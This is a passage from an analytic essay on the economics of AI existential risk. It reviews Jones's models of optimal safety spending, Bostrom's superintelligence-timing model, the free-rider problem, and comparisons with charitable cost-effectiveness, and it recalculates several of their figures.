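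| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
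| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best share, as in the 80% row, because a smaller sum does most of the job.

The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, questioned the gap between the simple rule and the baseline. Most of that gap comes from the responsiveness. At the best level of spending, Jones's curve implies a responsiveness of 0.275, more than 27 times the 0.01 used in the simple calculation. The two figures are consistent, since Jones offered 0.01 as a lower bound, but one guess accounts for most of the difference between a large programme and an enormous one.

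Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2% and a life worth between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations but zero in 33%, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

Jones still concludes in the published version of his paper, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. In an interview with Stanford's business school, which Gilson (2026) wrote up in January, he put that minimum at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

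### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones uses the pandemic to make such large sums believable. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

Jones admits that the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and few people think that 4% was the best amount to spend on it. Losing 4% of GDP once is also much easier than losing it every year for ten years. The 0.3% covers only deaths that happened despite the precautions, but the value of the precautions depends on the deaths they prevented. In one respect the comparison understates the case for spending on AI, because Covid-19 mostly killed old people, while extinction would also kill children with most of their lives ahead of them.

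In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Judith Chevalier (2025) points to another difference. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that lowers the risk of extinction from AI protects everyone else just as much, so its past willingness to save its own citizens may be a poor guide to what it would pay. Lashkari adds that Covid-19 deaths were visible and the costs of the response well defined, neither of which is true of AI. Climate change may be a closer parallel, and Lashkari puts American spending on it at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

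### When the best spending is zero

The full model also shows how small the risk must be before a selfish society should spend nothing. With *s* at zero, the left side of Jones's equation is 1. If the right side is smaller than that, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. With his baseline values, this happens when the ten-year risk is below

1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122) = 0.24%.

Superforecasters' estimates imply a ten-year risk of about 0.1% if the risk is spread evenly over the century, so a society that trusted them would spend nothing. Nearly every other estimate is high enough to justify spending large sums.

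But comparing the baseline with Jones's own rule of thumb reveals a problem with the calculation. He says that if a life is valued at $10 million, people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is a little more than a year's GDP per person, or about 12% of annual income for ten years. This would eliminate the whole risk, whereas in the baseline people pay 15.8% of their income a year for ten years and eliminate only a third of it.

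The two don't fit because the model measures costs and benefits in different units. Paying 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. The risk falls from 1% to 0.67%, and with a life worth 122 years of consumption, that is worth

0.33% × 122 = 0.41 years of consumption.

So the selfish person pays almost four times what she gets. The equation counts the cost of only one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten years. Correcting this means dividing the 122 by ten, which raises the threshold for spending anything from 0.24% to 2.4%. Jones's 15.8% is then the right answer for a risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%. The simple calculation has the same flaw, so its 1.8% is a reasonable sum for a single year, or 0.18% a year for ten.

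The next table applies both versions to the ten-year risks worked out earlier from published forecasts.

| Chance that AI kills a given person within ten years | Best share of GDP, as Jones calculates it | Best share, counting all ten years of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10% (superforecasters, risk spread evenly) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.37% (superforecasters, half the century's risk by then) | 5% | 0 |
| 1.3% (AI researchers' mean, spread evenly) | 19% | 0 |
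| 4.6% (AI researchers' mean, half by then) | 32% | 7% |
| 10% (Evan Hubinger's minimum) | 40% | 16% |

By a rough calculation, the optimal spending after the correction would be zero in more than four in five of Jones's simulations, instead of one in three. If the risk could be as high as 10%, it would be zero in about half. So the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases no longer holds for the range of risks he started with, though it still holds for people who think the danger is both large and close.

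Those people may be relying on weak evidence. Jones cites the AI Impacts survey of researchers, and Lashkari lists reasons to distrust it, including people's tendency to overstate small probabilities. Lashkari also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who complained that many of the questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

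### How much risk money can remove

The corrected model's result that a society facing a 1% risk should spend nothing depends on Jones's curve, and nobody knows the real one. No one has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, which Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats as the central problem for anyone who wants to regulate the pace of AI.

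Jones sets his curve by guessing how much spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk, then uses the same curve to estimate the effect of smaller sums. American GDP is about $31 trillion. On his baseline, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by only 0.00011 percentage points and save about 370 American lives in expectation. At $7.5 million each, Jones's figure for people who are ten years older, those lives are worth $2.8 billion, so the spending would not be worthwhile. But the first $10 billion should go to the best projects available, and there is no reason to expect them to achieve only as much per dollar as the average project in a $31 trillion effort. They would pay for themselves if they were about 3.6 times as effective as the curve implies.

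The same approach gives a test for Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP. Over ten years it would cost $3.1 trillion. The lives of 330 million Americans, at $7.5 million each, come to about $2.5 quadrillion. The spending therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

$3.1 trillion ÷ $2.5 quadrillion = 0.12 percentage points.

That is about an eighth of a 1% risk, or an eightieth of a 10% risk. Under Jones's baseline curve, the same spending removes only a thirtieth of the risk. Someone who finds it plausible that the spending would remove an eighth of the risk can accept his minimum, though not for the reasons in his model.

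It is unclear whether anyone could spend that much usefully. At $1 million a year for each researcher, $310 billion would employ 310,000 people, but few people have the training. Money could be spent faster on computing power, since much safety research consists of experiments on AI models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that starts with 5% of its computing power devoted to safety, 50% to making models more capable and 45% to customers. In this model, shifting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received while AI advanced to beyond expert level.

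On those figures, safety research is worth far more than it costs. But Gan took the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than from measurements, so the results show what safety research would be worth if the forecasters are right about how well it works.

Jones was more modest in a talk in August 2025. He ended by saying that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, was straightforward to justify, and then asked what an effective use of the money would be.

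### Taking AI's arrival as given

Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. In 2024 he asked how much extinction risk AI's economic benefits would justify, a question discussed in the next section. Lashkari doubts that the two questions can be separated, because most proposals for making AI safer also change how fast it develops. For example, requiring a company to test a model for six months before releasing it costs the government very little. The main drawback is that everybody waits longer for the model, and Jones's budget does not account for that delay.

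If delaying AI reduces risk with little loss, a society whose only option is to spend money will spend too much and get too little safety in return. In Gan's example, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the usual speed, so it reaches every milestone the same number of months late. By then its computing power has grown, so development needs a smaller share of it and the rest can stay in safety research. In the model, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the services they would have received over five years. The 8% figure assumes that safety research is only moderately productive. If it is much less productive, a company could not keep the risk low without falling too far behind its rivals.

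Slowing down gives researchers more time before the next model, but it also exposes people for longer to any danger from existing models.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider both decisions. In their baseline, a planner should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. This maximum is close to Jones's original threshold of 0.24% only by coincidence, since his figure is the lowest risk at which safety is worth paying for. Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI and ask how much consumption people should give up to be safe.

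In Jones's model, society chooses one level of spending and keeps to it for the whole period. Lashkari suggests a model in which people instead learn about the danger as AI develops. They might then start with a moderate programme and expand it if the danger looked worse, which would be cheaper than committing 15.8% of GDP in advance. Lashkari also suggests that people may dislike unknown odds and plan for the worst plausible risk, in which case they would spend more.

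### What governments pay when everyone is at risk

Chevalier tests Jones's value of life against a danger that governments already pay to reduce. An asteroid could also kill everybody, and no country can protect only itself. She estimates that American work on asteroid defence, including a successful test in 2022 that changed an asteroid's path, lowered the chance of a strike fatal to Americans by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. It cost about $3 billion. Spread over 340 million people, that is

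$3 billion ÷ (340 million × 0.000012) = about $0.75 million per life,

a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

She offers two explanations. People may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or they may not press for more spending because they find very small probabilities too hard to judge. The second seems likelier, given that 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. A third possibility is that the government found a cheap solution, and so paid less than the lives are worth. Similarly, a person who buys a $20 smoke alarm does not value her life at $20 divided by the risk it removes. The asteroid figure shows underspending only if Congress turned down other projects that were nearly as good.

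Her point about other countries is harder to answer. Most have spent almost nothing on asteroids because they can rely on the United States and Europe. They could rely on others for AI safety research too, and if rich countries restricted AI development instead, others might speed theirs up to take the profits. The society Jones models doesn't have this problem because it makes decisions as if it were one person.

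Real people are less selfish than the people in Jones's model, which raises the amount they would spend. An extension of the model lets people divide their income between consumption, foreign aid and AI safety. It estimates how much citizens care about strangers from what their countries already spend on life-saving aid, then counts the roughly eight billion people whom AI safety might protect. Even this slight altruism raises the simple calculation's 1.8% to about 4%. Since the extension starts from the same 1.8%, it probably needs the same correction for ten years of costs.

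### Actual spending on AI safety

No one publishes a complete total. The figures in the best list of charitable funders, *ai safety funder bulletin*, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 money. The list counts some grants twice, and many of its entries are estimates. Still, Shulman and Thornley's figure of under $100 million a year is now well out of date.

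The list leaves out governments and the AI companies' own work. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an outside estimate that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies called the estimate too low but would not give their own figures. Even if each of the 373 cost $5 million a year, they would add less than $2 billion. Computing power could add another $10 billion if the leading companies spent $200 billion a year on it and used 5% for safety, as Gan's model assumes.

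On these generous guesses, charities and companies together spend about $14 billion a year, less than a twentieth of Jones's minimum of $310 billion. The charitable money alone is about 0.006% of American GDP. This would be far too little if his original calculation were right, but after the correction the gap matters only to people who put the risk above about 2.4% or expect spending to reduce it more than his curve implies. For a government considering another $10 billion, it is more useful to calculate how much the money must cut extinction risk to break even, because that avoids guessing what a whole year's GDP could do. With American lives worth $2.5 quadrillion in total, the required cut is about 0.0004 percentage points. The previous section's figure of 0.0015 points was higher mainly because Shulman and Thornley discount future lives more heavily and assume a catastrophe that kills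 only five people in nine.

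## Weighing the risk against what AI could give people alive today

In a 2022 reply beneath *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, William MacAskill warned that the near-term case could turn people into accelerationists, who want AI to arrive sooner. He imagined people who start to take AI seriously because it could harm them, then realise how much it could also benefit them, up to "a digital immortality of bliss", and decide that the chance of disaster is small by comparison. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

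Such people would not necessarily be confused, because everybody alive today will die, most of them from diseases that a sufficiently capable AI might cure. A longtermist would see a fifty-year wait for the cures as very short compared with humanity's whole future, but for somebody who counts only the living, it is longer than the average person has left. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that even if AI threatens humanity's existence, people can think about it with the same ordinary tools they use for housing policy, medicine or war.

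### An operation that might kill the patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies the case for hurrying to build superintelligence. He deliberately leaves the term loose, but it roughly means AI that far surpasses people. He counts only people who already exist and asks when launching it would be best for them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. She may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months. He prefers this to the popular comparison with Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe. Holding off on superintelligence is not safe, since about 170,000 people die every day.

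His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Somebody with that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

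(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, 60 would replace 1,400 and the limit would be 33%. If those years were also twice as good as years are now, the limit would be 67%.

Even 33% is higher than most published estimates of the risk, including the AI researchers' mean of 18.3%. So on this model, hardly anyone who considers only people alive today should want to stop AI permanently.

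The 97% figure assumes that people value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Suppose instead that they discount later years by 3% a year, purely because they come later. The 1,400 years then shrink to the equivalent of 32.6 years and the 40 years to 18.2, so the limit becomes

1 − (18.2 ÷ 32.6) = 44%.

A discount rate of 3% is high for pure impatience. The British Treasury allows 0.5%, which would put the limit at 81%.

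### Choosing a launch date

Nobody really has to choose between now and never. In Bostrom's main models, safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, but people go on dying while they wait. A person's expected years are then

years lived before the launch + (chance of living to see it × chance that it succeeds × 1,400).

He gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch, or 1 in 40, to match the 40 years they have left. He also assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk every year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

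(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + *r*),

where *r* measures how fast the risk is falling. If it falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the answer is 18.6%. People who face a 50% risk today should therefore wait 9.4 years, until the risk is down to 18.6%. People who face a 10% risk should not wait at all.

As safety research gets faster, the best wait can first lengthen and then shorten. At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. It is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90%, because most of the risk is soon gone. The longest waits come from very high risks that fall slowly. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31 years, although the paper's table has 14, apparently by mistake.

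Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows how long it is best to wait when the risk falls by 10% a year, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
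| Life after AI twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year worth less than the one before | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting is a reason to launch later, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a success would bring, while the next few decades keep most of theirs. If AI would make life better, that is a reason to launch earlier, because people live the worse life for every year they wait. If the improvement is big enough, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, since impatient people want the better life soon. But no improvement justifies launching regardless of the risk, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however large the improvement.

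The last row allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. This reluctance makes the best launch date somewhat later, but if the risk starts at 50% or 80%, the launch would still have about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

Many ethicists also think that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait for a safer one and people with miserable lives have less to lose. He considers an opposing view, that a life is full at about seventy, so later years add little. On that view, a launch mainly endangers the young, who have not had their seventy years. He rejects it because people's low opinion of old age probably comes from the illness and loneliness that now go with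 it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Fast development and a short pause

So far the model has assumed that safety research is equally productive at every stage. Bostrom expects research to go much faster once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once it exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for another five years and 2% after that.

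In this scenario, the best pause between building the system and launching it is nine months if today's risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, they should build it at once in both cases and then pause for 1.3 years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth" because waiting reduces the risk only slightly before the system exists, but greatly in the first year or so afterwards.

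He also considers safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Instead of fixing the date in advance, people can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines are crude, and in one scenario they lower the average risk at launch only from 22.9% to 20.6%.

The advice to build quickly and then pause is risky to follow only halfway. In the five-year scenario with a 20% risk today, building the system at once and then pausing for 1.3 years lowers the risk to about 10%. Building it at once without the pause leaves the risk at 20%, while taking the full five years without a pause lowers it to about 15%. Anyone who helps speed up AI now is therefore relying on somebody else to pause later, probably in the middle of a race.

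Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong. One that comes too early may persuade people that pausing is pointless. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses he recommends. Government bans and international agreements could last longer, but he thinks they carry more of the risks he lists.

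### What a year of waiting costs

There is a rule of thumb behind these results. Suppose that the risk today is 10%, and take 1,000 people. If they launch now, an expected 900 of them survive to enjoy the long life that follows. If they wait a year, some of them die first, so the launch has to be safer to leave the same 900 alive. Waiting is worthwhile when

fall in AI risk > share of people who die that year × chance that a launch today would succeed.

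This is a slight approximation, and it ignores the value of the year they spend waiting, which is tiny next to 1,400 years.

At the paper's death rate of 2.5%, 25 of the 1,000 people die during the year. For 900 of the remaining 975 to survive, safety research would have to cut the risk by nearly a quarter in that year, from 10% to 7.7%.

The actual death rate is much lower than 2.5%. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.78% of eight billion. So about 8 of the 1,000 people die, and the risk has to fall by only 0.7 points. The average person has about 40 years left, but because the world's population is young, most of its deaths are decades away. Assuming a constant 2.5% moves many of those deaths into the next few years, which makes a short delay look three times as deadly as it is.

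The next table puts the actual rate into the basic model, again with a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| | Paper's death rate (2.5%) | Actual death rate (0.78%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk at which to launch | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| Best wait from a 10% risk | None | 4.5 years |
| Best wait from a 20% risk | 8 months | 11 years |
| Best wait from a 50% risk | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The waits in the last column are upper limits, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The correction also matters less if life after AI would be much better, since waiting then means losing enjoyment as well as lives. If life would be twice as good and people discount at 3%, the launch risk falls only from 25% to 16%. Still, under the basic model, launching at once is no longer the best choice for people who face a 10% risk.

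Correcting the death rate also affects the choice between rushing and taking five years when nobody will pause. At the paper's rate, a hurried launch with a 20% risk leaves 80% of present people alive to benefit, while taking five years leaves 75%. At the actual rate, taking five years leaves about 81%, so rushing has no advantage.

The young and the old also have conflicting interests, which an average obscures. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low yearly risk of death that superintelligence is supposed to bring. She loses no expected years of life by waiting while she is young, so any fall in the AI risk is worth waiting for. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5% chance of dying within the year. If the AI risk is 10%, he should wait a year only if that risk will fall by nearly five percentage points in that time. The median age in the world is a little over 30,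 so most people are much closer to the 20-year-old's position. If they voted purely in their own interest, they might well choose a longer delay than the one that maximizes everyone's total years of life.

### How much depends on the 1,400 years

Many critics object to comparing a launch now with no launch ever. The timing models address part of this objection, but in most of them, only superintelligence lowers the death rate. Medicine will improve in the meantime, perhaps with help from weaker AI. Bostrom grants that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait. If people knew that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, no more people would die during a fifty-year wait for a safe launch than would now die during a wait of less than ten years.

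He tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to 0.07% as soon as a system capable of superintelligence exists, before anybody launches it. If that system exists today and the risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. At half the discount rate, the best pause is nearly 15 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a drop is, but he doubts that weaker AI would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Those obstacles might also delay a superintelligence's treatments.

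The size of the gain matters even more. With 40 years left on average, the highest risk that still raises life expectancy in the launch-or-never model is:

| Years that AI adds to the average life | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 5% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 1,360 | 97% |

An AI that cured several common cancers but did nothing about ageing might belong in the top row. Many experts put the risk above 5%, so a 5% limit would rule out a launch on their estimates.

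People also lose less by waiting if AI would add fewer years to their lives. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to each life, the risk is 10%, and 1,000 people wait a year. The 8 who die during that year miss a 90% chance of 20 more years, a loss of about 140 years. The others get one certain year before facing a 10% chance of death, which is worth about 100 years between them. The net loss is 40 years, and a fall in the risk of 0.07 percentage points would make up for it. With 1,400 years at stake for each person, the risk had to fall ten times as much. The case for hurrying therefore depends on AI making lives very long, and nobody knows whether superintelligence could do that.

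Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, which cause many deaths among the young. That would increase the gain in life expectancy if the superintelligence solves ageing. A reader who doubts that it would, or that it would do so within the lifetime of people now alive, has to allow for that doubt separately.

### What people want besides more years

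A critic commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation leaves out much of what people care about, including their children having happy lives and the world not ending. Bostrom answered that concern for children does favour a later launch, but that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. He thinks these two concerns may roughly cancel out.

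The first half of the reply is fair, but the losses from a failed launch and a late one do not obviously cancel. A parent loses her own life and her children's if the launch goes wrong, while if it comes too late she loses her parents, whose deaths she has probably always expected. Many people would find those losses very different, even if the number of years lost were the same.

Bostrom said that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had put aside. That is a reasonable way to divide a research problem, but it means the paper describes people who would be content for humanity to end as long as they got enough years themselves, and few people are like that. A later section covers how far reasons to value humanity's continuation should change the decision.

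Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way, they would have gambled everything on very slim hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come much closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. He also wrote that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct, only worth exploring as one part of a more complex view.

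The comparison with surgery raises the issue of consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would make that choice for eight billion people without asking most of them. The critic said the paper leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom answered that patients also need to know the odds, and that someone can work them out without settling who should decide. He expects the real decision won't come from an ideal or fully legitimate process anyway. His answer justifies calculating the odds, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result.

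The arithmetic also leaves out who benefits. If only one person in ten receives the treatment and the rest keep their 40 years, a successful launch gives an average of 176 years. Launching then raises the expected average at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for nothing. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can equally stand for the share of humanity that dies. A plan certain to kill 90% of people so that the other 10% could live for 1,400 years would pass the simple test, with an average of 140 years. Almost everyone would call that plan monstrous. Anyone who thinks a 90% chance of killing everyone is less bad needs to explain why, particularly since extinction would leave nobody to carry on.

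The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%. But survivors might live in misery or servitude under such a system, or under people who used an obedient one to rule everyone else. Including those outcomes would lower the tolerable chance, though nobody can confidently estimate by how much.

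Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so his objection does not depend on concern for unborn generations. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, though readers may well remember the 97% figure rather than this caveat.

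### Wealth alone would justify much less risk

Before he modelled safety spending, Charles Jones studied when people should use AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he found that longer lives change the answer dramatically. In one version of his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when people adopt it. He also considers AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

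The answer depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ, and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. The 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives these limits on the acceptable risk:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
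| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, people who are already comfortable gain little from being much richer, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%, respectively. Halving the death rate raises the limit on acceptable risk so much because extra years do not lose their value in the same way, and a longer life directly offsets the risk of a shorter one.

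Jones does not assume a 1,400-year life, so his result is harder to dismiss as the product of one extreme premise. It still requires AI to double life expectancy, which would be an enormous medical achievement. It also counts people born later, at a discount, so it does not test only what people alive today want. Jones points out that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk. He also admits that his model, like cost-benefit analysis, does not treat extinction as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, and that treating it as worse could lower his limits.

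Houlden (2024) extends the model to a six-month pause. The extension assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, and that the pause lowers this risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, the pause makes people slightly worse off because they wait longer for the growth. It helps when extra wealth keeps its value and either people discount the future only a little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. In 2025, Houlden corrected a coding error in a separate calculation of the best length of pause. The error had hidden some cases in which pausing was worthwhile.

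### Safety work with and without a delay

People who want AI soon for its benefits have the most reason to fund safety work that doesn't delay it. If AI offered no benefits, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would give the average person 1% of their remaining 40 years, or about five months. If a successful launch brings 1,400 years of life, as Bostrom assumes, the same reduction is worth 14 years, so anyone who accepts his premise should value it 35 times as much.

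Better safety research can also bring the launch forward. In his basic model with a 50% initial risk, research that cuts the risk by 50% a year instead of 10% shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 3.4%. This research might include better methods for detecting hidden goals, stronger security against theft, and tests that researchers run while development continues. These projects use money that could be spent elsewhere, but an accelerationist can't object that they delay cures for dying people.

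Slowing AI down is harder to justify to people who count only the living. Imagine that a government required six months of testing before the launch of a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, changes made because of the tests would have to lower the risk by about 0.35 percentage points to make up for the deaths during the delay at the actual death rate, or 1.1 points at the rate the paper assumes. Researchers would easily achieve either reduction if they make as much progress on a finished system as Bostrom expects. But if a less careful rival used the six months to launch first, the delay could lead to more deaths and leave the risk higher than before.

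## Deciding whether to give your own money or time

People can want a danger reduced and still have no reason to pay for it themselves. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it affects public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* ("EA" stands for effective altruism) points out that AI safety is a public good, because anything that makes extinction less likely protects everybody.

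Suppose that $10 billion of safety work cuts everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, and that every dollar contributes equally. A gift of $1,000 is one ten-millionth of the total, so it lowers the giver's own risk by

0.001 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

At $10 million a life, the value Jones uses, that is worth a tenth of a cent to her. If she cares about 150 friends and relatives as much as herself, it is worth 15 cents. Scott Alexander's warning that AI might kill "you and everyone you know" therefore gives her little reason to donate, even if it gives her reason to worry. Even a billionaire would get little safety for his money. If he spends $100 million a year and values his life at 180 years of consumption, as in Jones's simple calculation, paying for the whole $10 billion programme himself would get him only $18 million worth of safety.

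A tax differs from a donation because it makes everybody else pay too. If Congress charged 330 million Americans $30 each, the selfish person would pay $30 for a reduction in risk worth $10,000 to her. She should support the tax even if she expects the programme to achieve only 1/300 of the promised reduction. She can consistently do that and still never donate to an AI safety charity.

To someone who cares about all eight billion people alive today, the same $1,000 gift looks very good, because it saves 0.8 lives in expectation, or one life for every $1,250. But that person also has to compare it with other uses of the money.

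### Malaria nets, chickens and AI

In 2022 several writers, including Alexander, argued that people could make existential risk a priority without caring about future generations. Eli Lifland, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, doubted it. He found it suspicious that people who give future lives full weight and people who give them none should end up doing the same work. So he estimated what it costs to save one present life, or to do as much good for animals:

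| Use of the money | Cost per present life saved, or equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

At face value, AI beats global health by 12 to 1. Lifland nevertheless called the options roughly equal because he thought the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. For AI, he started from an old estimate that an extra $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk. He assumed the spending would last 30 years and the total risk was 10%, so $3 billion would save 8 million lives in expectation. For pandemics, he started from an estimate of about $104,000 per life, which its source called conservative, and divided it by 100. He meant to treat nuclear war as equally tractable but divided the nuclear estimate by only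 10, so on his own assumptions the nuclear figure should have been $125.

The animal figure depends on how a chicken's suffering compares with a person's, and some people's answers would make animal welfare look far more cost-effective than $450 suggests. A farmed chicken lives for between 40 days and two years, so a campaign against cages mostly helps birds that have not hatched yet. A donor who counts only those already alive would have to ignore most of that benefit, or explain why unhatched birds count and future people don't. One possible explanation is that the chickens will hatch whatever the campaign does, whereas people who never exist because of extinction miss nothing. Human extinction would also end factory farming, and a donor who cares mainly about animals might count that in favour of extinction.

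Lifland thought the government cost-benefit test was the wrong standard for a donor. The US government may be right to pay millions of dollars to save an American life, but someone who wants to help people anywhere should look for the cheapest lives to save. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* agrees. Some readers had compared Jones's $10 million with the $5,000 a health charity needs to save a life. The $10 million is what safety is worth to the person who gets it, and the $5,000 is what it costs to provide, so the gap between them doesn't show whether AI safety is a good buy.

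In a reply to Lifland, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, agreed that making existential risk the *top* priority probably requires valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. But he thought it could be a contender for top priority even for people who count only present lives, and that ordinary concern for future generations, well short of strong longtermism, would be enough to make it the top priority.

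### The price at which the two are equal

Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of eight billion people, or 80 million lives in expectation. GiveWell (2021), in estimates last updated in November 2025, puts the cost of saving a life through its top charities at $3,500 to $5,500. Saving 80 million lives at those prices would cost between

80 million × $3,500 = $280 billion and 80 million × $5,500 = $440 billion.

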